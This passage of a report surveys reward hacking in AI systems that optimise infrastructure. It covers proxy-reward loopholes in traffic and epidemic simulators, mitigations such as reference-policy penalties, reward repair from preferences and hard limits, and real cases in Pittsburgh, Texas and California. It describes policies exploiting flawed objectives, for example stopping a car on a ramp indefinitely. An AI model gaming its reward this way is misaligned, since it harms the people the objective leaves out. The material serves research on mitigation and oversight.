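| Training | Traffic | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.3 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different actions | −1,290 | −12.3 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different occupancy | −1,150 | −11.2 |
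| True reward | −930 | −2.7 |

In traffic, the occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic, it closed 11%, or 21% with the best variant. It prevented the disaster in both cases but was a weak way to find a good epidemic policy. These figures use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which an operator wouldn't have. The theory suggests a strength of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but calculating $r$ also requires the true reward.

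*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* combines this approach with worst-case planning. It considers every possible true reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and looks for the policy whose worst result across them is best. In its experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case results than those produced by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known concerns, and identifies the weights under which the policy does worst. A council could use this to find, for example, that its signal plan is most vulnerable if pedestrian waits matter more than the formula assumes. The method can't identify concerns that nobody listed.

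### Whose reference policy?

The guarantee compares the new policy with the old one, so it does little for people whom the old policy served badly. Suppose pedestrians cross within 20 seconds 1% of the time under a city's existing timings. A new policy that raised this to 50% would have a $\chi^2$ of about 24, the same as the policy that blocks the ramp half the time. The penalty discourages any large change, whether it exploits a loophole or is a reform. A heavier penalty for change in Boston's school timetable would have had the same drawback.

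Each stakeholder also has a different $r$. A formula that counts only vehicles might have a correlation of 0.9 with drivers' interests and −0.2 with pedestrians'. The theorem would then provide no guarantee for pedestrians, however close the new policy stayed to the old one.

Even with a single true reward, the penalty can rule out the best policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking may also stop legitimate improvements. An example with three policies shows how:

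| Policy | Proxy score | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 |
| Best | 20 | 5 |
| Loophole | 60 | 10 |

The best policy beats the reference only if the penalty is less than 2 points per unit of distance, and beats the loophole only if the penalty is more than 8, so no penalty lets it beat both.

Opryshko and colleagues looked for a suitable penalty in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. When they used one common method to turn the trained networks into policies, no suitable penalty existed in any run of three tasks, but one existed in every run of the fourth. With another common method, one existed in 0–60% of runs, depending on the task and the measure of distance. These tasks are very simple, and a penalised program might still improve on the reference, as it did in traffic. But the result is consistent with the epidemic figures, where the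 best policy was evidently far from the reference.

The paper's own method needs no reference policy. Whenever the program has a surprising new experience, it trains one copy of itself with that experience and one without, and scores both by the values it has learned so far. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the program discards the experience. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all seven test tasks, although training took up to about four times as long on the robot-control tasks. The method requires some initial data without any hacking, and it can't detect a flaw that is already in the reward for that data, such as a formula that ignores pedestrians even on ordinary days.

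### Repairing the formula

If the best policy is far from anything people have tried, the formula itself has to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written formula and learns a correction to add to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{proxy}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $g_t$ is a neural network, which starts at zero. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds. A program trains a policy on the current formula. It then runs that policy and a reference policy several times each, and people say which run they prefer in each pair. The program fits a new correction to all the answers so far and starts again.

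Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method chooses between them by minimising a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{pref} + \lambda_1\,\underset{D^+}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{D^-}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{better})^2\big]$$

$g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$, and $L_{pref}$ is large when the corrected formula disagrees with people's answers. The next term discourages changes to the pairs $D^+$ that the written formula already ranked correctly. In the pairs $D^-$ that it ranked wrongly, the last term discourages changes to the run people preferred. The program therefore fixes a wrong ranking mostly by lowering the score of the run people liked less.

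How the program corrects its scores affects what it tries next. In the invented ramp example, stopping the car scores 22.7 and merging scores 20. Suppose a smoother way to merge, which nobody has compared yet, scores 21. If people prefer merging to stopping, the program could raise merging to 23, but it would then choose ordinary merging. If it instead lowers stopping to 19, the smoother merge has the highest score and the program tries it in the next round.

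The method uses the reference policy for comparison, not as a limit on what it can learn. It worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference, so a poor or unfair existing policy needn't hold it back. The written formula, however, must contain some useful information. When the method started from a random formula, it failed to reach near-optimal performance in a small grid world.

The repaired formulas led to better policies than the reference on the traffic and epidemic tasks. After two rounds, the method did much better than all its rivals on the epidemic task, and on the traffic task it matched a method that learns a whole reward from people's preferences. New policies trained for longer on the repaired formulas did as well or better on these two tasks, but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulator.

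Each round required 361 comparisons for traffic and 6,241 for the epidemic. At one minute per comparison, two rounds would take about 12 hours for traffic and 208 hours for the epidemic, though a minute is a short time to judge two complete runs of an epidemic.

Simulated judges made these comparisons, with some random error. Performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the grid world, which meant that a judge who had been right 90% of the time was right only 75%.

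Real stakeholders would also contradict each other for good reasons. Suppose all eleven drivers in the ramp example compare stopping with merging. The ten on the main road prefer stopping, and the driver on the ramp prefers merging. The usual statistical model of such choices, which this method also uses, converts a ten-to-one vote into a lead of about 2.3 points for stopping. The written formula already gives stopping a lead of 2.7, so the repair would barely change the formula and would leave the driver permanently stuck on the ramp.

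A theorem behind the method guarantees that, once training settles, the new policy is at least as good as the reference. It assumes that the repaired formula agrees with every answer, which is impossible if two people answer the same question differently. An operator could instead repair the formula separately for each group and compare the corrections. This would show where the groups disagree, but the operator would still need a rule for combining the results.

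### Setting hard limits

Designers can add constraints without a reference policy or thousands of comparisons. If the ramp formula had included a two-minute limit on each car's wait, it could not have stopped the car for good. A constraint can also protect a particular group by name.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that this approach "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. Part of that difficulty is knowing what to forbid. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) proves that a cap on cheating guarantees a simulated cleaning robot a minimum true score relative to its proxy score, but the proof depends on the cap covering every way to cheat in that small world. A penalty for distance from a reference policy can discourage even a loophole that nobody has thought of.

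The other part is choosing the number for the limit, which may be easier than choosing a weight. At the junction where cars, buses and walkers share 90 seconds of green, an optimiser whose formula leaves out walkers gives them only the required minimum. Any minimum between 20 and 45 seconds brings the full score within 2% of the best possible, while a minimum of seven seconds loses about 6%. A rough limit can therefore recover most of what is lost by leaving walkers out of the formula.

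That calculation relies on a full score that all three groups accept. A driver who gives walkers no weight would object to every second above zero, and a walker who gives cars no weight would ask for all 90. But they would be arguing about seconds of green, which both can judge without understanding the rest of the formula.

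## How are wrong objectives found and corrected in running services?

People can agree on a minimum crossing time for pedestrians that is too short, and a simulator may not reveal the mistake. Measuring a running service's effects on real people can reveal such mistakes. But in Pittsburgh, where software has timed some traffic signals since 2012, the published tests measured almost nothing except vehicles.

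### Pittsburgh's signals

To minimise vehicle delay at each intersection, Surtrac schedules each group of vehicles travelling close together as one job, as a workshop schedules orders. In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe how the system looks two minutes ahead and can revise the order of jobs every second.

Suppose the main road has a green light, and eight cars will reach it in 5 seconds and take 16 seconds to pass. Two cars are waiting on the side street and need 4 seconds of green. Each change of lights takes 5 seconds. Ten pedestrians also want to cross the main road, which they can do only while the side street has its green. If one of them presses the button, that green has to last 24 seconds. Ignoring later traffic and counting one person per car, the delays in seconds are:

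| | Main road first | Side street first |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, button not pressed | 52 | 82 |
| Vehicles, button pressed | 52 | 242 |
| Everybody, button pressed | 312 | 292 |

The side street goes first if the formula counts everybody, but the main road goes first if it counts only vehicles. In this example, pressing the button even adds a reason to make pedestrians wait, because the long time they need to cross would hold up eight cars.

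The main result comes from researchers driving the twelve busiest routes through the nine intersections in March 2012, before the switch, and again in June. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*, waiting time fell by 40.64% overall, with reductions ranging from about 28% in the evening to 50% at midday, even though traffic was roughly 5% heavier in June. The test did not cover quiet side streets or pedestrians.

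Pedestrians noticed a problem within months. On the message board of BikePGH, a local walking and cycling group, hiddenvariable (2012) started a thread, *PG*, about the new signals. Another user, who mostly walked in the area, replied that walking anywhere took twice as long as it should because "all your metrics are based on cars". In November 2015 the same user wrote that nothing had improved. Such posts are good evidence of who noticed the problem and when, but not of how long anyone waited.

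Other accounts agree that pedestrians complained but disagree about the response. *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (Mobility Lab, 2018) reports that pedestrians complained early on of extremely long waits, and that the operators responded quickly. In *CMU, Pittsburgh’s Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* (Daniels, 2015), a city engineer described a different problem. The timing of the walk lights near Bakery Square, a shopping and office complex, had confused pedestrians, and the city had to adjust it. The city may well have made that adjustment quickly, even if the long waits continued elsewhere.

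Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* traces the longer waits to the system's cameras, which mostly watched vehicles. Stephen Smith, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the scheduling model applies equally to pedestrians and that the hard part is getting accurate data about them. But Todd Derr, a BikePGH volunteer, told The Pitt News that sensors wouldn't necessarily help "unless they change something else about their system". Derr had a point, because even a perfect count of pedestrians won't shorten their waits if the formula gives them no weight.

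### What did anyone measure for pedestrians?

The developers recognised the conflict early and tried to reduce it. By November 2013, Xie and colleagues had added a rule for side streets with little traffic. When somebody presses the button there, the system changes the lights just after the main group of cars has passed, so the pedestrian can cross without stopping those cars. They charted the longest pedestrian waits at one intersection on 31 May 2013, using a scale from 40 to 100 seconds. These waits were comparable to the average that a standard engineering formula predicts, so the true average may have been lower than predicted.

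That is mildly reassuring about one crossing on one day. It doesn't show whether switching to Surtrac made waits longer, because there are no figures from before the change. The timing also started only when somebody pressed the button, so it left out anyone who gave up or never pressed it.

In *Real-Time Traffic Control for Sustainable Urban Living*, Xie, Smith and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that work on real-time traffic control had focused mainly on vehicles. They extended their method to balance delays between vehicles and pedestrians, then tested it in simulation and at selected intersections. A larger upgrade followed at the city's request. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes plans to run the upgrade at all 50 intersections by the end of August 2019, with walk signals expected to be on for 20–70% more of the time.

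This last figure is a forecast from a preliminary analysis of selected intersections, and it concerns the length of the walk signal, which is only loosely related to how long pedestrians wait. With a 90-second cycle and a 10-second walk signal, a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment waits about 36 seconds on average. Lengthening the signal by 70% reduces that to about 30 seconds, a drop of only 17%.

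The claim that Surtrac made pedestrians wait longer therefore relies on reports from people who walked there, although the system's design makes it plausible. The city could have established a baseline by timing pedestrians' waits with a stopwatch for a few days in March 2012.

By October 2022 Pittsburgh was planning a different kind of system. The slide deck *SmartPGH* (Thompson-Graves, 2022) lists an upcoming purchase of "multimodal" adaptive signals, along with separate counts and delays for buses, bicycles, pedestrians, cars and trucks. It also states that most of the city's signals already gave pedestrians a walk light in every cycle without anyone pressing a button. BikePGH (2026) still campaigns for automatic walk lights and longer crossing times.

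### Cutting the power to the gas supply

Two services that didn't use AI show the same kinds of error on a larger scale. In February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants across Texas while demand for heating rose sharply. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers to prevent a complete collapse. At the worst point, the cuts totaled 20,000 megawatts. Utilities spared circuits that served customers on their lists of critical users, such as hospitals.

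Gas production and processing sites need electricity, and they supply fuel to many of the state's power plants. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a joint inquiry in November 2021. It found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed had not been identified as critical or otherwise protected from the cuts.

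Suppose a utility cuts 100 megawatts of demand, and two of those megawatts run the compressors that feed a 300-megawatt power plant. The plant shuts down, and the shortage grows by 200 megawatts. The rule for choosing whom to cut off wrongly assumed that the cuts would not affect the supply of power.

Nobody knows exactly how much this added to the disaster. The inquiry attributed about 43% of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and other weather, and 21.5% to power losses at gas facilities. But some of those power losses came from fallen lines rather than deliberate cuts, and the inquiry didn't separate the two. Better lists would have helped, but they would not have stopped wells from freezing.

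In 2011, after a smaller round of cold-weather blackouts that year, FERC and NERC had recommended that utilities review which gas facilities to protect. The review was voluntary, and many gas companies never applied for protection. Texas passed a law on critical gas facilities in June 2021. An early draft of the state regulator's rule would have let companies apply for an exemption for a $150 fee. Legislators objected, and the regulator adopted a stricter version in November.

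### California stops counting delay

For decades, California's environmental reviews judged a new building or road largely by its effect on traffic delay. Engineers graded nearby junctions from A to F, and a developer whose project lowered a grade might have to pay for wider roads. The measure, called *level of service*, was supposed to protect the environment, but it counted only drivers' delays near the project.

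Suppose a developer can build 100 homes either downtown or at the edge of the city:

| | Extra delay at the nearest junction | Driving per household | Total driving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 5 s per car | 20 miles | 2,000 miles |
| Edge of the city | 1 s per car | 60 miles | 6,000 miles |

The homes at the edge score better on level of service because the roads beside them are empty, but they put three times as much driving on everybody else's roads. In the terms used for the simulator experiments, level of service had the wrong concept and the wrong scope.

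Planners in San Francisco were questioning level of service by the early 2000s, partly because bus and bicycle lanes also scored badly on it. In 2013 the legislature passed Senate Bill 743, which required the state to find a replacement. The state chose *vehicle miles travelled*, the total distance people drive because of a project. It finalised the rules in December 2018 and made them compulsory in July 2020.

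Homebuilders objected to the cost of reducing driving from suburban projects, and some transport agencies didn't want the measure applied to their road schemes. This resistance changed the final rules, which let agencies choose another measure for projects that add road capacity. Cities can still use level of service in their own plans, outside the environmental review.

The new measure is also a proxy. It counts a mile in an electric car the same as a mile in a petrol car, and a mile to a distant hospital the same as a mile to a nearby shop. But California changed what its objective measured, which it could not have done by giving any existing term more weight.

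### Why correction took so long

| | Who saw the error early | Main correction | What slowed it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | People on foot, 2012 | Upgrade planned for 2019 | Sensors and tests designed for vehicles |
| Texas | Federal inquiry, 2011 | State law and rule, 2021 | Voluntary protection, then a dispute over exemptions |
| California | City planners, early 2000s | Law in 2013, compulsory from 2020 | Years of drafting, and objections from builders and road agencies |

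Somebody noticed each error long before anyone with authority corrected it. By contrast, Boston withdrew its school timetable within 15 days because each family could immediately look up what it would lose. A pedestrian who waits an extra half-minute may never learn that thousands of others do too.

The sources of resistance also differed. There is little sign that anyone in Pittsburgh opposed shorter waits for pedestrians, so better measurements alone might have sped up the work. Texas already had a report describing the problem but needed someone with the power to make companies act on it.

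### What to watch after the switch

Operators can compare the rewards a system earns in service with those they expected from testing, as Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*. This helps find broken sensors and bad simulators, but it can't reveal that the reward itself is wrong. Surtrac, for example, did what its formula specified on the busy routes that researchers drove, and its published scores were excellent.

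Operators therefore need to track measures that the objective leaves out. For a vehicle-based signal controller, these would include how long people wait to cross, how many cross against the light, and how often traffic backs up beyond the last sensor. Operators should start recording them before the switch, or, like Pittsburgh, they will have nothing to compare them with.

It should also break down the results by group and place, as it would in a simulation. In Pittsburgh, for example, drivers on the twelve busiest routes were one group, and the cyclist who complained on the message board about crossing two Surtrac intersections "the 'wrong' way" belonged to another.

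Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Measuring waiting times would not have shown that the lights near Bakery Square were confusing. Thompson-Graves lists records from 311, the city's line for complaints and requests, among the data for Pittsburgh's next system. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because people with more time, confidence or English are more likely to complain. An operator can use complaints to decide where to send somebody to look, then measure the problem there.

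Changes by the operator's own staff can also suggest that an objective is wrong. The upgraded Surtrac lets city employees alter the shortest and longest green times at each intersection. If they lengthened the minimum green at 12 of the 50 intersections, and nine of those were near schools, the formula or its constraints would probably be leaving out something about schools. The city would learn this only if staff recorded the reason for each change as well as the new setting.

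The hardest people to monitor are those who stop using the service. Derr thought that Surtrac encouraged people to cross against the light. Anyone who does so without pressing the button is not recorded as demand, so the crossing seems to need less time for pedestrians. A camera or an observer can count everyone who crosses, but finding those who now take another route or drive requires a survey.

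All of this creates work. Shen and colleagues warn that watching many measures can overwhelm engineers with false alarms, and they note that a method for detecting anomalies needs some definition of an anomaly. One way to limit the work is to run a new version in the background first. Rapid Flow, the company that markets Surtrac, did this with the upgrade. Its staff analysed the logs from intersections running the new version in the background, made fine adjustments and brought more intersections online.

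### A report that records what the system is for

Operators learn little from monitoring a system if nobody remembers what its designers expected. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that operators update for as long as the system runs. It records the objective and the reasons for it, the measures that people watch but the system doesn't optimise, known failures, and who can challenge the system. It also includes a log of every revision and what prompted it.

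Their most detailed example for infrastructure is an invented one on a real freeway near Oakland, California. A central program recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars near an exit, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = v_{des} - |v_{des} - v(t)| - \alpha\sum_i \max\big[h_{max} - h_i(t),\,0\big]$$

where $v(t)$ is the overall speed of traffic and $v_{des}$ is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The gap between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle ahead is $h_i$, in seconds, and the program loses points if it falls below $h_{max}$, which is one second. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. A collision ends the simulation, so the program also loses all the points it could have earned later.

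If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the cars follow 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.08 = 19.92$. If some slow diesel trucks then leave the freeway and the remaining traffic speeds up to 22 metres per second, the reward rises to 21.92, regardless of where the trucks go.

Something like this happens in the example's change log:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
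| October 2020 | The first report covers a system tested only in simulation. |
| January 2021 | The system goes live. The state transport department, Caltrans, agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. |
| February 2021 | Results are worse than the simulator predicted. Engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the program. |
| April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles. Officials start tracking these vehicles but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased. |
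| May 2021 | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit. Officials discuss this and change nothing. |
| June 2021 | Residents near Emeryville, the next city, complain of noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. An emergency meeting sets up a task force. |

The gap between predicted and actual reward revealed the bad simulator in February, but the problem with the trucks showed up only in other measures. Officials had those measures in April but did not act for ten weeks, until people outside the system complained. By then the diesel drivers had left the exit, and the drop in diesel congestion there could easily have looked like an improvement.

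The log helped Caltrans connect the noise in Emeryville with the trucks at the exit, which residents and engineers might otherwise have treated as separate problems. But a log can contain mistakes. According to one section of the example, the diesel problem first appeared with the February version, but according to the log it first appeared in April.

Much also depends on who attends the meetings. Oakland and Berkeley could contest the system's performance every six weeks, but Emeryville, where the trucks went, had no such right. Caltrans could decide whether to include public comments in later reports. An operator that controls both the system and the record of complaints about it has an obvious reason to omit some of them.

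There is no sign that any operator of public infrastructure has kept a Reward Report for a live system. Gilbert and colleagues' other examples cover a Meta chatbot, a game-playing program and a film-recommendation site. Outsiders evidently compiled the chatbot report, since it repeatedly mentions information that Meta hadn't made public. The film site's report reconstructs real changes since 1997, which suggests that a long record is feasible, though a film site angers fewer people than a freeway does.

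### Who has to look?

The operator has the data and the controls, so it must do the routine monitoring. A supplier may be the only one who can explain the formula. Neither is well placed to judge whether the formula is fair, and the people who lose from it may live in another city. Somebody independent therefore needs access to the objective and the results, and the power to demand a change. The law provides for some of this access and power.

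The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a *safety component* in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

When they do, Annex IV of the Act will require the supplier's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter, which is close to a duty to write down the objective and its weights. The supplier must give the documentation to the authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it. The supplier must also monitor the system in service, and the operator must provide human oversight and report serious incidents.

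Outside review is much weaker. Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk infrastructure systems can check their own compliance without an independent assessor. The Act requires many public bodies to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and it gives affected people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it exempts infrastructure systems from both. A pedestrian who waits under the formula therefore has no right to see it, although a regulator could read it.

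Many traffic optimisers may escape even these duties. A component counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Smith and colleagues describe Surtrac as leaving the safety limits to a conventional controller, while the AI only allocates green time. A supplier with a similar design could argue that its software serves efficiency and is not a safety component. That argument is weaker for software that decides how much water to release from a dam, because a bad decision could flood a town.

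In the United States, the main federal guidance on AI in industrial control systems is voluntary. The cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published it in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to understand the risks, question their suppliers about AI, keep people in charge, and make sure that equipment can fail safely. These steps help protect against breakdowns and attacks, but offer little protection against a system that works perfectly on the wrong objective. The guidance also doesn't require anyone to disclose the objective or have it reviewed.

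Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal departments include two requirements about results, which Shen and colleagues quote. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule to guard against unintended ones, and must publish information on how well a system meets its programme's objectives. But a department could satisfy the second requirement by publishing good scores on a bad measure, and the rules don't cover a city's traffic signals.

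When a city buys a system, it can ask for more than the law does. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes using procurement to secure audits, ways for residents to seek redress, and a periodic decision on whether to commission the system again. In Pittsburgh, such a contract could have required the supplier to disclose the vehicle-delay formula and to measure pedestrian waits before and after the switch. The city could then have made each expansion, from nine intersections to 50 and beyond, depend on the results.
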